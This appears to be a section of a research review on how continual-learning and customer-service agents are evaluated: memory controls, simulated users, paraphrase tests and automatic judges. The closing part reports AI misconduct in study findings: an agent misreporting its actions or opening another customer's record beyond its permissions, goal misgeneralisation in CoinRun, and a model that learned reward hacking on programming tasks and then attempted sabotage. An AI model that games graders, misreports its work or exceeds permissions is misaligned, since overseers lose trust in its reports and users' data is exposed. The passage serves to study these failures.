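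### A faster start without a better finish

Even when experience helps, its measured effect depends on when researchers score the agent's work. In *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch*, Qin, Deng and colleagues (2026) gave five agents a series of small machine-learning projects. Each agent had 30 minutes per project to build a predictive model or find a formula that fits the data. It could submit as many solutions as it liked and chose one as final. The researchers scored every submission on a hidden test afterwards, so the agent never saw those scores while it worked.

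The stateful agent keeps its session and files from one project to the next, while the reset agent begins each project with an empty workspace. The projects form nine families of three to five projects each. Three families are artificial classification problems, one is formula-finding, three are forecasting, and two are prediction from tables of real data. Leaving out the first project of each family, when the agent has no experience yet, gives 32 comparisons per agent.

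Many of the real datasets are well known, so a model may have learned in training which methods work on them. Qin and colleagues therefore gave the datasets neutral names.

Even when names are neutral, an agent can reuse a solution it found earlier in the same stream. In the artificial "shared regime" family, the data fall into two groups with a different rule in each, and the agent is supposed to work out the rules anew for each task. But the published formulas use one pair of rules for all odd-numbered tasks and another for all even-numbered tasks, so three of the four later tasks repeat rules the agent has already met. Averaged over the five agents, the stateful agents' first solutions were 9.4 points better than the reset agents' in this family, compared with 3.4 and 4.3 points in the other two artificial families. Recall may explain part of this larger advantage.

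Qin and colleagues measured speed and quality together. At each moment, they took the best hidden score among the solutions submitted so far and averaged it over the time budget $B$:

$$U=\frac{1}{B}\int_0^B \max_{j:\,t_j\le t} r_j\,dt$$

Here $r_j$ is the score of solution $j$ and $t_j$ is the time the agent submitted it. The score is zero before the first valid solution. The table gives the stateful agent's advantage on this measure ("search"), in the best solution found at two moments, and in the solution it finally chose, all on a scale of 0 to 100.

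| Agent | Search | Best solution after 25% of the time | Best solution at the deadline | Chosen solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | +21.3 | +44.6 | +1.7 | +0.4 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | +20.9 | +26.7 | +6.9 | +7.6 |
| Opus 5 | +7.5 | +18.3 | −0.8 | −0.9 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | +6.1 | +11.4 | −1.2 | −0.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | +3.0 | +18.9 | −0.5 | +0.2 |

On average, the stateful agents' lead shrank from 24.0 points after a quarter of the time to 1.2 points at the deadline. Only Sonnet 4.6 ended with substantially better solutions, and its average lead comes mostly from two of the nine families, formula-finding (+41.2) and energy forecasting (+18.5). Over the other seven, its lead averages 1.2 points.

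The search gains come mostly from reaching a valid solution sooner. Kimi K3 took 9.5 minutes to reach its first valid solution with experience and 18.7 minutes without. With solutions worth about 73 points, that 9.2-minute lead in a 30-minute run is worth roughly 22 points on this measure, about Kimi's whole gain. GPT-5.6-Sol's 2.4-minute lead is worth about 6 points, again close to its total gain. When Qin and colleagues started the clock at each run's first valid solution, Kimi's gain fell to 1.5 points and GPT-5.6-Sol's became slightly negative, while Sonnet kept a gain of 6.6 points.

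An agent can get a head start without learning anything about the data. In one forecasting task, the stateful Sonnet recognised the format from the previous task, reused its code and refitted the models. Its first solution had an error of 0.532, lower than the 0.596 of the reset agent's final solution. Reusing working code saves time, but it isn't evidence that the agent understood how the two datasets were related.

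Chance could also account for some of these gains. Qin and colleagues ran most comparisons once, but repeated the one for GPT-5.6-Sol three times. Its search gain varied by up to 7.14 points between repeats. They call this variation small relative to the overall effects, which is true for Kimi and Sonnet. But the variation is larger than GPT-5.6-Sol's own gain of 6.1 points and GPT-5.4's gain of 3.0, and almost as large as Opus 5's gain of 7.5. If the repeats covered only some of the families, an average over all nine would vary less.

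The group result is more convincing than the result for any one of these three agents. If experience made no difference and each gain were equally likely to be positive or negative, all five gains would be positive only about 3% of the time (1/32). The evidence supports an early advantage from experience in general, but it isn't enough to rank GPT-5.6-Sol against Opus 5 or GPT-5.4.

### Relevant notes, irrelevant notes and no notes

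Qin and colleagues ran another experiment to separate knowledge from leftover code and conversation. Every task began with a new session, and only written notes could pass from one to the next. After each project, the agent recorded claims, the evidence for them, when they applied and when they might fail. There were three conditions:

- matched memory, with notes from earlier tasks in the same stream;
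- shuffled memory, with notes from a different stream;
- no memory.

The difference between matched and shuffled memory measures the value of relevant content, while the difference between shuffled and no memory measures the effect of having notes at all. Qin and colleagues tested four agents on the four later tasks of the energy-forecasting stream. The table gives the advantage, in points, of matched over shuffled memory.

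| Agent | First solution | Search | Chosen solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | +2.6 | −15.5 | +1.0 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | +3.9 | −27.3 | −3.2 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | −2.9 | +25.6 | −0.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | +5.9 | −0.9 | +0.2 |

Compared with shuffled notes, matched notes improved the first solution for three of the four agents but had no consistent effect on the final one. Sonnet's final solutions were 14.7 points better with matched notes than with none, and 14.9 points better with shuffled notes. For GPT-5.4, the gains were 5.0 and 4.8 points. Without the shuffled condition, the experiment would have seemed to show that memory helped.

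At least two things could explain why irrelevant notes did as well. The shuffled notes may have been partly relevant. In one published case, they came from forecasts of weekly health data and daily exchange rates, and advice about checking for seasonal patterns would also apply to electricity. Alternatively, the runs without notes may have gone badly by chance, since each average covers only four tasks. Adding a condition with equally long notes about something other than forecasting would help to separate the effect of general advice from the effect of having any text at all.

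Individual cases show how relevant notes can help or hurt. On a solar-power task, matched notes suggested a seasonal pattern that repeats every 96 measurements. The agent checked the new data and corrected the period to about 288. Its first solution had an error of 0.54, against 1.41 with shuffled notes, though the final errors were much closer (0.41 and 0.48). On another energy task, matched notes led Sonnet to treat the dataset as one it had already seen, and it stayed with the kind of model the notes recommended. It finished with an error of 0.59. Shuffled notes led it to search more widely, and it finished with an error of 0.54, the same as with no notes.

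### Changing only where a skill applies

A correct lesson can still lower an agent's average score if the agent uses it on the wrong tasks. In *Task-Specific Agent Memory for Continual Learning*, Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026) isolated this effect with an agent that repairs short programs. The bugs belong to nine families, such as errors at the boundaries of a range or in sorting order. After each round, a model proposes a new "skill", a written instruction of at most 360 characters, and the system keeps it if it passes a set of tests. New programs have different names and test cases, so the agent can't succeed just by copying an old repair.

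In each of eight learning runs, the system accepted one skill, which was for boundary errors. Cheng and colleagues had saved every program the agent wrote with and without this skill, so they could calculate two scores from the same programs, one with the skill used on all tasks and one with it used only on boundary errors. Nothing else differed, so neither a better skill nor a lucky run can explain any difference between the scores.

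| Use of the skill | Average score over the run |
|---|---|
| No skill learned | 0.775 |
| Learned skill used on every task | 0.713 |
| Learned skill used only on boundary errors | 0.816 |

The skill raised the score on boundary errors by 0.398 but lowered it on four other families by between 0.117 and 0.461. A researcher who looked only at the overall score in the second row would have concluded that the agent had learned something useless. A persistent instruction has the same weakness as this shared skill, because the agent reads all of it in every conversation. The phone company could reduce the risk by showing the agent rules about picture messages only when a customer asks about them.

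Cheng and colleagues then ran 27 more streams of the same length, with the families in random order, and let the agent build up separate skills for several families. At the end, the agent scored 0.862 with the right skill for each task, 0.764 with the initial instruction and 0.686 with the wrong skill. All the texts had the same length, so the amount of text can't explain the differences. The test with shuffled notes followed the same logic, but here relevance clearly mattered, perhaps because a short rule for one kind of error contains less general advice than a set of forecasting notes.

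In one of the study's other comparisons, the system made all the extra model calls but never installed a new skill. The score stayed at 0.775, so the calls themselves had no effect. In another, the system chose a skill from a memory with the same number of entries by matching words instead of by family, and its average score over the run was 0.026 lower.

The benefit depends on knowing which family a task belongs to. The average over the 27 streams was 0.848 with the correct labels, 0.810 when the system had to work out the family itself, and 0.793 for an agent that learned nothing. The benefit also depends on the model. With GPT-OSS-120B, the agent scored 0.914 with task-specific skills and 0.909 without learning, a difference that chance could explain. That model could already repair most of the programs, so there was little left to learn.

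### Tasks that punish a habit

An agent that has learned to check its assumptions and one that repeats what worked before can behave identically as long as the old approach still works. Researchers can tell them apart by including a task on which that approach fails.

Qin and colleagues included a control of this kind in their formula-finding stream. The formulas look complicated but become simple after a suitable change of variables, and most are symmetric, so an agent may come to expect symmetry. The fourth formula contains a cubic term that breaks the symmetry. An agent will notice this if it tests for symmetry, but will get the formula wrong if it assumes symmetry.

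The published results average this task with three others in the stream. On that average, Sonnet's final solutions improved by 41.2 points with experience, Kimi's got worse by 10.9, and both GPT models' got worse by 2.9. We would need separate scores for the fourth task, the control, to learn whether agents had applied the symmetry habit too widely.

A more informative example arose by accident when Opus 5, in its first project on a set of competition tasks, started a large computation and ran out of time before submitting anything. It wrote itself a rule to submit a simple solution within about three minutes. On a later task, it followed the rule, trained on part of the data and made only two valid submissions. The reset agent made eight and scored 0.998, compared with 0.978 for the agent that followed the rule. The rule prevented another empty submission, but Opus 5 also explored less.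 Competing use of the computer affected the timing in these runs, so memory may not account for the whole difference.

### Knowing what there was to learn

When an agent fails to improve on real tasks, it may have missed the pattern, or noticed it but failed to use it. *LatentGym* (Mittal, Castellani and colleagues, 2026) uses simple games in which the experimenter chooses the pattern and so knows exactly what the agent should learn.

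In one game, the agent must guess a whole number between 1 and 1,000 and learns after each guess whether the target is higher or lower. Repeatedly halving the range takes up to ten guesses. But over ten games, the target is always one of two numbers, such as 137 and 793. An agent that notices this needs only one or two guesses in the later games.

In this version, an agent only needs to recall old answers. Another version draws new targets from a hidden range, such as 1,400 to 2,400 when the stated range is 365 to 10,365. Old answers are then of little direct use, but an agent that has worked out the hidden range can save three or four guesses. Comparing the two versions would separate recall from learning a rule more cleanly than most realistic tasks can.

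Mittal and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, none of which is a leading model now. Without a hint, all three often began later games by halving the full range again, even though the same three numbers kept coming up. In the version with a hidden range, Gemini wrote before the tenth game that all earlier targets had been between 1,461 and 2,278, then guessed 5,365. A score alone could not have shown that Gemini had identified the pattern but not used it.

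The experimenter can also tell the agent the pattern. If the agent then succeeds, it had failed earlier because it hadn't found the pattern, but if it still fails, it has trouble using the information. In some games, models did worse with a full explanation than with a vaguer prompt, because they applied the pattern too rigidly or broke the rules of the game to satisfy it.

Mittal and colleagues measure discovery and use separately by having one agent play the first few games and then hand its complete record to another, which plays the rest. If we change only the first agent, the difference in later scores measures how informative the early games were, and if we change only the second, it measures how well each agent uses the same information.

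One experiment compared two versions of Qwen3-8B, one trained on separate number-guessing games and the other on sequences of games with a common pattern. When both were given the same record, the version trained on sequences scored 13% to 30% higher in the remaining games. When the version trained on sequences supplied the record instead, later scores were only 0.7% to 17.4% higher. Training on sequences therefore helped mainly with using information in this game, though the balance was different in some other games.

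A company could run the same test on a support agent by giving its memory to another agent. If the second agent does well where the first did badly, the notes in that memory were good and the first agent used them badly.

### Frozen and updating memory in a new domain

When an agent moves to a new kind of task, its old memory may help immediately, or it may affect how well the agent learns from the new tasks. Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Disuse*, measured both. Their agents first gathered experience on household tasks in a text-based simulation, then moved to simulated science experiments. The agents worked under three conditions:

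- Frozen: the agent starts every science task with the same household memory and saves nothing new.
- Fresh start: the agent begins with an empty memory and learns from the science tasks.
- Household start: the agent begins with its household memory and learns from the science tasks.

The table gives average progress on the science tasks in per cent. An agent without memory reached 48.8%. Hippocam is Zeng and colleagues' system.

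| Memory system | Frozen | Fresh start | Household start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hippocam | 78.9 | 55.9 | 75.1 |
| ACE | 62.7 | 52.5 | 66.5 |
| ReasoningBank | 53.3 | 48.6 | 37.4 |
| Mem0 | 51.7 | 50.7 | 22.6 |
| A-Mem | 42.1 | 73.9 | 65.9 |

In the frozen test, Mem0 and ReasoningBank both beat the agent without memory, which on its own suggests that household memories are slightly useful. But when the two could add new memories, they did much worse with household memories than with an empty store, and Mem0 scored 28.1 points lower. Old and new memories may have competed for the few places in the prompt, but the scores alone can't confirm this.

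A-Mem shows why the fresh start matters. It reached 65.9% while learning the science tasks with household memory, but 73.9% when it started with empty memory. The household experience therefore lowered its score, and its improvement over the 48.8% of an agent without memory came from the science tasks. Without the fresh-start condition, that improvement could be mistaken for successful transfer.

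Hippocam did best when frozen, so learning during the test can't explain its result. But the size of its lead may differ for other changes of domain. When agents moved from answering questions to checking factual claims, all the systems scored between 55.8% and 61.8% when frozen, close to the 59.3% of an agent without memory. Zeng and colleagues also had to adapt some of the rival systems to these tests, and the original developers might have set them up differently.

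### Which control answers which objection

No single run rules out every alternative explanation, and few experiments need all of these controls. Researchers can choose controls based on what they want to claim.

| Rival explanation for a higher score | Control that excludes it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The later tasks were easier, or the model could already do them | Reset agent on the same tasks | Asawa and colleagues |
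| The agent had more text about earlier tasks, and the memory system's organisation added nothing | Full history in the prompt | Asawa and colleagues |
| Any notes of the same length would have helped | Shuffled notes or the wrong skill | Qin and colleagues; Cheng and colleagues |
| The system made more model calls | The same calls without installing what the agent learned | Cheng and colleagues |
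| The agent reused old code or files | New session in which only notes carry over | Qin and colleagues |
| The model remembered a famous dataset from training | Neutral dataset names | Qin and colleagues |
| The agent recalled an earlier answer | New answers that follow a known hidden rule | Mittal and colleagues |
| An old habit happened to fit the new tasks | A task on which the habit fails, scored separately | Qin and colleagues, though without a separate score |
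| The agent had better information, not a better way of using it | Two agents that continue from the same record | Mittal and colleagues |
| The agent learned during the test instead of using older experience | Frozen memory | Zeng and colleagues |
| The new tasks alone would have taught the agent as much | Learning agent that starts with an empty memory | Zeng and colleagues |

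## Simulated users, reworded requests and automatic graders

In customer-service tests, the agent learns about the problem mainly from the simulated customer's messages. Hsu and Lu fixed the number of picture-message and mobile-data tasks in each batch, but GPT-4.1 wrote everything the customers said. If a simulated customer names the fault in the opening message, the agent faces an easier task than the one the researchers chose, so the shift it faces depends partly on the simulator.

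### What the simulated user is told

Jain and Sandhu (2026), in *UserProxyBench*, describe the hidden scripts that simulated users follow in the τ-bench family. Each contains a persona, a goal, and the facts that the user does and doesn't know. General guidelines add rules of conduct, such as waiting for the agent to ask before giving details. An experimenter can vary four things:

- the hidden goal, meaning what the customer wants and what they will settle for;
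- the persona, for example someone who knows phones well or someone who needs every step explained;
- the willingness to cooperate, which covers how readily the customer volunteers details, follows instructions and puts up with mistakes;
- the wording, from full sentences to fragments with typos.

To test a change in the mix of requests, the experimenter has to hold the last three constant, as Hsu and Lu did for personas. Any of the three can also be the change being tested. For example, the phone company could keep every fault the same and replace patient customers with impatient ones.

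The model playing the customer doesn't always follow its script. In one telecom conversation, the customer opened with a name and phone number that the agent was supposed to ask for. In another, the customer claimed to be turning off airplane mode but never called the function, so the phone didn't change. In a third, the customer said a picture message had gone through when the last check had failed. The early disclosure makes the task easier, while the false reports mean the agent has to fix the phone using wrong information.

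### Rewording a request

Rewording is the mildest change in user tasks, because the customer wants the same thing and the same repair is correct. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measure its effect with a ratio:

$$R_{\text{prompt}}=\min\left(\frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{para}}}{\text{Acc}_0},\,1\right)$$

Here $\text{Acc}_0$ is accuracy on the original requests and $\text{Acc}_{\text{para}}$ is accuracy on paraphrases. A ratio of 0.8 means the agent lost a fifth of its accuracy.

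The researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. They used 165 questions from GAIA, which call for web searches, files and code. From τ-bench they used 26 airline tasks, after dropping 24 in which an earlier audit had found errors. GPT-4o wrote five paraphrases of each task in the style of hurried users, with abbreviations and typos. On τ-bench, the researchers also instructed the simulated customer to keep up that style. Each agent attempted every original task five times, at temperature zero where the model allowed it.

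Most models still performed well when tools failed or data formats changed, but their sensitivity to reworded requests varied widely. Most of the leading models lost little accuracy on τ-bench, while several dropped markedly on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that an airline agent has few valid actions to choose from, so a slight misreading has limited effect, whereas on GAIA it can lead to a completely different web search. The simulated user may also reduce the effect of rewording, because it can restate a garbled request more clearly later in the conversation.

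Some paraphrases weren't equivalent to the original questions. One original question asks for the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. A published paraphrase asks for the population of Paris, which removes two steps of reasoning. Paraphrases like this can raise accuracy and offset losses on others.

The study also measured how consistently agents succeeded or failed when they repeated the same task. If an agent succeeds in a share $\hat p$ of its five attempts at a task, its outcome consistency on that task is $(2\hat p-1)^2$. This is 1 when all five attempts agree, 0.36 when four do and 0.04 when three do. The average was low for all 15 models, including the newest, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Agents tended to take the same kinds of action in each run, but in a different order.

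This matters for the paraphrase ratio, which compares only totals. Suppose the phone company's agent attempts 100 requests once as written and once reworded:

| | Solved when reworded | Failed when reworded | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solved as written | 45 | 15 | 60 |
| Failed as written | 15 | 25 | 40 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

Accuracy is 60% both times, so the ratio is a perfect 1, although 30 customers got a different result. If the agent had solved the reworded versions of ten more requests that it failed in their original wording, accuracy on the reworded requests would have risen to 70% and the ratio to 1.17. The cap would then lower the ratio to 1, although 40 results had changed.

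The cap can also make a robust agent look fragile. If wording has no effect but chance produces ratios of 0.9 on one benchmark and 1.1 on another, the capped values average 0.95. Counting gains and losses separately avoids both problems, but some results would have flipped without any rewording. If 24 of the 100 results also differ between two runs with the original wording, only about six of the 30 flips are due to the paraphrases.

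### How far the simulator moves the score

Several studies kept the agent and its tasks the same and replaced only the simulator, the model that plays the customer. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) did this in *Lost in Simulation* with GPT-4o as the agent, and Jain and Sandhu tried seven simulators with GPT-5.5 as the agent. *Rufus-Air* (2026), a report on training an open model, compares four agents under three simulators, and the table gives the largest change it found.

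| Study | Agent | Tasks | Simulators | Success, lowest to highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seshadri and colleagues | GPT-4o | Retail | 4 | 67.0% to 75.9% |
| Jain and Sandhu | GPT-5.5 | Telecom | 7 | 83.3% to 96.5% |
| Jain and Sandhu | GPT-5.5 | Airline | 7 | 64.0% to 92.0% |
| Jain and Sandhu | GPT-5.5 | Retail | 7 | 58.8% to 88.6% |
| *Rufus-Air* | GLM-4.5-Air | Retail | 3 | 57.0% to 80.7% |

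Jain and Sandhu ran each task only once per simulator, so small differences in their data mean little, but chance alone wouldn't produce a 30-point gap on 114 retail tasks. Researchers who switched simulators between the spring and summer tests could easily mistake the effect of the new simulator for the effect of a shift in user tasks.

Some tests are much less sensitive to the choice of simulator. In *AppWorld-UL* (2026), a GPT-5.5 agent's scores had a standard deviation across simulators of only 2.2 points for tasks and 1.4 for scenarios, and 4 of 312 simulated replies were wrong. The simulated user mainly answers when the agent asks for help, so it has less room to improvise. *BizAgentBench* (2026) also reports a small spread. Its simulated user broke the protocol on 4 of 50 tasks, and on none after the developers specified the order of the customer's actions and when to hand control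 back to the agent.

A simulated user that holds information back doesn't necessarily make the work harder. In the programming tests of *SWE-INTERACT* (2026), GPT 5.5 revealed its requirements over more turns than Opus 4.7 did when playing the user, and sessions were often 1.5 to 2 times as long. The agents' final work was better with GPT 5.5, partly because it inspected the work more closely and criticized it in more detail.

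### Simulated customers and real people

None of these comparisons shows which simulator behaves most like real users. To test this, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play the customer in τ-bench's 165 retail and airline tasks and ran 31 simulators on the same tasks (*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*). The agent, GPT-5.2, succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% with simulators.

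People wrote much less than GPT-4o. Messages of three words or fewer made up 29% of theirs and 1% of GPT-4o's, and GPT-4o was polite about three times as often. In one task, the customer wants to return an air purifier. The person typed only a name and postcode, the login failed, and the conversation took eight turns. GPT-4o gave the same details in a full sentence, the agent found the order at once, and the conversation took three turns.

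Simulators built specifically to imitate users erred in the other direction, as agents succeeded less often with them than with human users. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the simulators' trouble following complicated scripts, so a low agent score doesn't show that a simulator is realistic.

Seshadri and colleagues also recruited people in four countries to play the customer in 18 retail tasks. GPT-4o succeeded 45.2% of the time with US participants. That figure isn't comparable with the 67% to 76% in the table, because the researchers picked three tasks at each of six difficulty levels. This selection set the success rate with a simulated customer at 50%, so the overall gap between simulated customers and US participants is only about five points.

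The gaps at single levels of simulated success were larger. On tasks the agent had failed all five times with the simulator, it succeeded 30.8% of the time with people. Selection probably explains some of this, because an agent with a true success rate of 30% on a task will still fail it five times in a row 17% of the time. On tasks with a simulated success rate of 60%, the rate with people was 39.0%, though each level has only three tasks.

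Success also differed between groups of customers, from 50.6% for speakers of Standard American English to 39.4% for speakers of African American Vernacular English. An agent's success rate could therefore drop because different people start writing in, even if they ask for the same things, and a test with one default simulator would miss that drop.

### Errors that belong to the simulator

Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations of each kind to see who was at fault.

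| Source of the failure | Simulated customer | Human customer |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | 48.9% | 24.5% |
| Customer | 40.0% | 62.2% |
| Both | 2.2% | 11.1% |
| Other | 8.9% | 2.2% |

The participants were also acting from a script, so some of their mistakes may come from misreading it, which a real customer wouldn't do. The left column is the worrying one for an agent that learns from its failures. Hsu and Lu's system looks for a missing rule after every failed conversation. If the simulator caused two in five of those failures, the system would keep adding rules to the instruction to fix faults the agent didn't have. Hsu and Lu used a different agent and different tasks, so the real share could be much lower.

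Jain and Sandhu found that the simulator also broke its script at least once in 24.4% of successful conversations. The most common error was giving information too early, which happened 480 times and changed the success rate by only 4 points on average. Straying from the goal happened 134 times and lowered the success rate by 52 points. Early disclosure still changes the test, because in successful conversations the agent made about one fewer tool call when the customer did this.

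Two simulators can therefore produce the same score through different conversations. GPT-5.5 solved 94.7% of telecom tasks with either Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-4.1-mini as the customer, but Sonnet kept to its whole script in 47.4% of conversations and GPT-4.1-mini in 73.7%. These script figures come from a language-model judge that missed some breaches. In 23 of the 54 telecom conversations where the customer skipped a required action on the phone, the judge found no breach.

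A simulator that gives the wrong success rates might still rank agents correctly. In *Rufus-Air*, all three simulators ranked the four agents in the same order on telecom tasks. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) compares six simulators' rankings of nine agents with a ranking by real users' satisfaction. The best simulator reached a Kendall correlation of 0.67, which without ties means that 6 of the 36 pairs of agents were reversed. The simulator with the highest combined score for realism and ranking reached only 0.44, or about 10 reversed pairs.

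Kantharuban and Mueller (2026), in *CUEing User Simulators*, found that simulation methods rank differently when judged by how human they sound than when judged by how well they reproduce the results of real users. Their own method, which turns records of real conversations into persona instructions, reproduced human success rates and failure patterns better than other persona methods. They used human data from the study by Zhou and colleagues, so this isn't independent evidence.

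Asking a simulated user to behave more like a human can make its results less realistic. Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone and show frustration. On 50 tasks, the share of polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the human 11%, but expressions of uncertainty rose from 7% to 13%, further from the human 6%. Averaged over groups of similarly difficult tasks, the gap between simulated and human success rates grew from 0.18 to 0.29. It is safer to use the same simulator throughout the experiment, repeat the main comparison with another, and have people complete a small sample of the tasks.

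### Grading the same transcripts again

When no program can check the result, researchers often have a language model grade the conversation. Such a judge may pass a transcript today and fail it tomorrow. To measure this noise separately, they save the transcripts and have the judge grade them several times. A full rerun adds the variation of the agent and the simulated user. If these sources are independent, their variances add up:

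$$\sigma^2_{\text{rerun}}=\sigma^2_{\text{agent and user}}+\sigma^2_{\text{judge}}$$

Ma, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *MM-ToolSandBox*, repeated both the grading and the full runs for a benchmark from Apple in which agents use images and 511 tools to complete 258 scenarios. The table gives the standard deviation of the success rate, in percentage points, over three gradings and over three full reruns.

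| Agent | Judge alone | Full rerun |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.95 | 1.21 |
| Kimi 2.6 | 0.79 | 0.70 |

The columns are comparable only if both describe the same configuration. The reruns used GPT-5.4 with high reasoning effort, but the regraded transcripts aren't labeled with an effort level. Their average score of 42.5% is close to the 41.5% that GPT-5.4 scored with high effort and well above its 36.1% with medium effort, so they probably used high effort too. The set of scenarios may have been different, because the regraded percentages fit counts out of 265 better than counts out of 258, which suggests that they came from an earlier version of the benchmark.

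Taken at face value, subtracting the judge's variance from the total for GPT-5.4 leaves a standard deviation of $\sqrt{1.21^2-0.95^2}\approx 0.75$ points for the agent and the user. For Kimi, the same subtraction gives a negative variance, which is impossible. Three runs are too few for this calculation because, with normally distributed scores, the 95% confidence interval for a standard deviation extends from about half the estimate to six times it. The judge noise that Ma and colleagues observed is small compared with the gaps between strong and weak agents, but these data are not enough to tell whether the judge or the agent varies more.

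The total score can also stay nearly constant across repeated gradings while individual verdicts change. If the judge's verdicts were effectively coin tosses on 25 of 265 transcripts and the same every time on the rest, the total would have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{25}/2=2.5$ transcripts, or 0.94 percentage points. That would barely affect a leaderboard, but an agent that learns from its failures could learn from each wrong verdict.

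Regrading can't reveal an error that the judge makes every time. To look for such errors, three experts labelled 100 transcripts. The judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, agreed with the experts' majority label on 86. It failed 12 transcripts that they had passed and passed 2 that they had failed, so the success rates based on its grades are probably too low.

Other judges were more lenient, though they ranked the agents in almost the same order. Claude gave GPT-5.4 and Kimi 41.5% each, while Gemini 3.0 Flash gave them 46.4% and 50.4%. A Qwen judge scored Qwen agents 6.8 points higher than Gemini did, but other agents only 1.3 points higher. A judge's strictness largely cancels out in a before-and-after comparison if it applies equally to all requests, but not if the judge is stricter about picture messages, because that affects the score more when picture messages are common.

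Judges can also check the simulated user, so that conversations in which the user failed can be discarded. When Ma and colleagues discarded the conversations their judge flagged, GPT-5.4 rose to 45.8% and Kimi fell to 41.3%, which broke the tie between the two models. But the judge had caught only 4 of the 10 user failures that a human annotator found in the sample, and it had wrongly flagged 17 other conversations. Incoherent agents also confuse the simulated user, so discarding these conversations can remove failures that the agent caused.

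### When a check of the final state is enough

A program that grades an agent by comparing the final state with a goal always gives the same transcript the same grade. This check is enough when the designers know every acceptable outcome, the final state records everything that matters, and the steps the agent took don't matter. Restoring mobile data on a simulated phone is one such task.

Testers need a judge when the result is a free-text explanation, or when the agent must do something that leaves no trace in the database, such as asking the customer to confirm a return. For τ-bench, Rabanser and colleagues therefore had a language model search the transcripts for unauthorised changes and skipped identity checks, while the database check still determined success.

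Ma and colleagues also used both methods. In scenarios where the final state scored at least 0.8 out of 1 for closeness to the goal, the judge failed 52% of GPT-5.4's attempts and 48% of Claude Opus 4.5's. An exact check might have rejected some of these attempts too, because a final state with a wrong name or an extra entry can still score 0.8, so the percentages don't show how many failures an exact check would have missed.

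Customers may disagree with both. In the study by Zhou and colleagues, people considered the task a success in 70.6% of the conversations that the database check had failed, and a failure or only a partial success in 33% of those it had passed. The check may be wrong in some of these cases, because some of the older τ-bench tasks contain errors, but it can also be right when the customer disagrees, since a customer can be happy with a refund of the wrong amount. A phone company that wants to know whether its customers are satisfied has to ask them, before and after the mix of requests changes.

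## Whether trained conduct carries over to new kinds of task

An agent can complete its tasks and still misreport what it did, exceed its permissions or comply with harmful requests. Developers train models to avoid this behavior, often on ordinary chat. The phone company's agent might, for example, learn to decline when a caller asks for another customer's address, but still open that customer's record once it has a tool for doing so.

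Researchers test whether trained conduct carries over with the same protocol they use for task success. They train the conduct on one kind of task, measure it on another, and compare the result with a control that lacked that training. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes two assumptions behind such training. One is that good conduct survives when the model gets tools and a new harness, and the other is that it survives in new real-world situations. Researchers also have to measure skill and conduct separately, because an agent that loses the ability to act also stops doing harm.

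### A coin at the end of every level

An early controlled case comes from the video game CoinRun, in which the agent starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward only for reaching a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, then tested them with the coin in random places. The agents still ran skilfully to the end of the level and generally ignored the coin.

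Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that the agent keeps its abilities after the shift but pursues a different goal from the one that training rewarded. During training, reaching the coin and running to the right earned the same reward, so scores on the training levels could not show which goal the agent had learned.

An agent that ignores the coin will still run into it fairly often, so the raw success rate is a misleading measure of whether an agent is trying to get the coin. *CoinRun* (2023) gives figures for a similar experiment, in which the standard agent got the coin in 59.13% of test levels and a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The 3.63-point difference may only mean that the standard agent was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

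A little variety in training made a large difference. When Langosco and colleagues put the coin in a random place in 2% of training levels, far more agents went for the coin at test. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that agents trained with the coin anywhere in the last fifth of a level could also handle coins placed anywhere in the level.

Another game changes only proportions, as the telecom study did. The agent collects keys and earns a reward for each chest it opens. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good policy. When tested with twice as many keys as chests, the agents still routinely gathered all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although the extra keys gained them nothing. A subpopulation shift can therefore expose a wrong goal even if the agent has encountered every kind of object before.

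### Why safe conduct may be harder to generalise

Conduct could carry over less well than skill because it depends more sensitively on the details of a task. Slutzky, Slor and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?*, express this with the Lipschitz constant of the rule that links each task to the right behaviour:

$$\mathrm{Lip}(f)=\sup_{V_1\neq V_2}\frac{\|f(V_1)-f(V_2)\|}{\|V_1-V_2\|}$$

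Here $V$ describes a task and $f(V)$ is the best behaviour for it. If the constant is large, two almost identical tasks can require very different behaviour, so examples of one are a poor guide to the other. For a simple class of control problems, Slutzky and colleagues prove that requiring robustness to disturbances can make the constant arbitrarily larger.

They also ran experiments on a simulated control system, a simulated quadcopter and a LLaMA-3.2 agent working in customer-management software. In each, they trained one agent to imitate a safe teacher and another to imitate a teacher that ignored risks. They measured how closely each agent matched its teacher rather than its reward, because safety rules can lower the reward any agent could earn. On the training tasks, both teachers were about equally easy to imitate. On new tasks, the safe teacher was considerably harder to imitate.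 This supports the theory, though imitation is only one way to train conduct and LLaMA-3.2 is far from a leading model.

### Misconduct that spreads from programming tasks

Bad conduct can carry over too. Reward hacking means earning a high score from a grader without doing the task, for example by getting a program past its tests without solving the problem. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) told a model about such tricks, in its prompt or through extra training documents, and then trained it on real programming tasks with graders it could fool. The model learned to cheat, and on unrelated tests it also attempted sabotage and cooperated with malicious actors.

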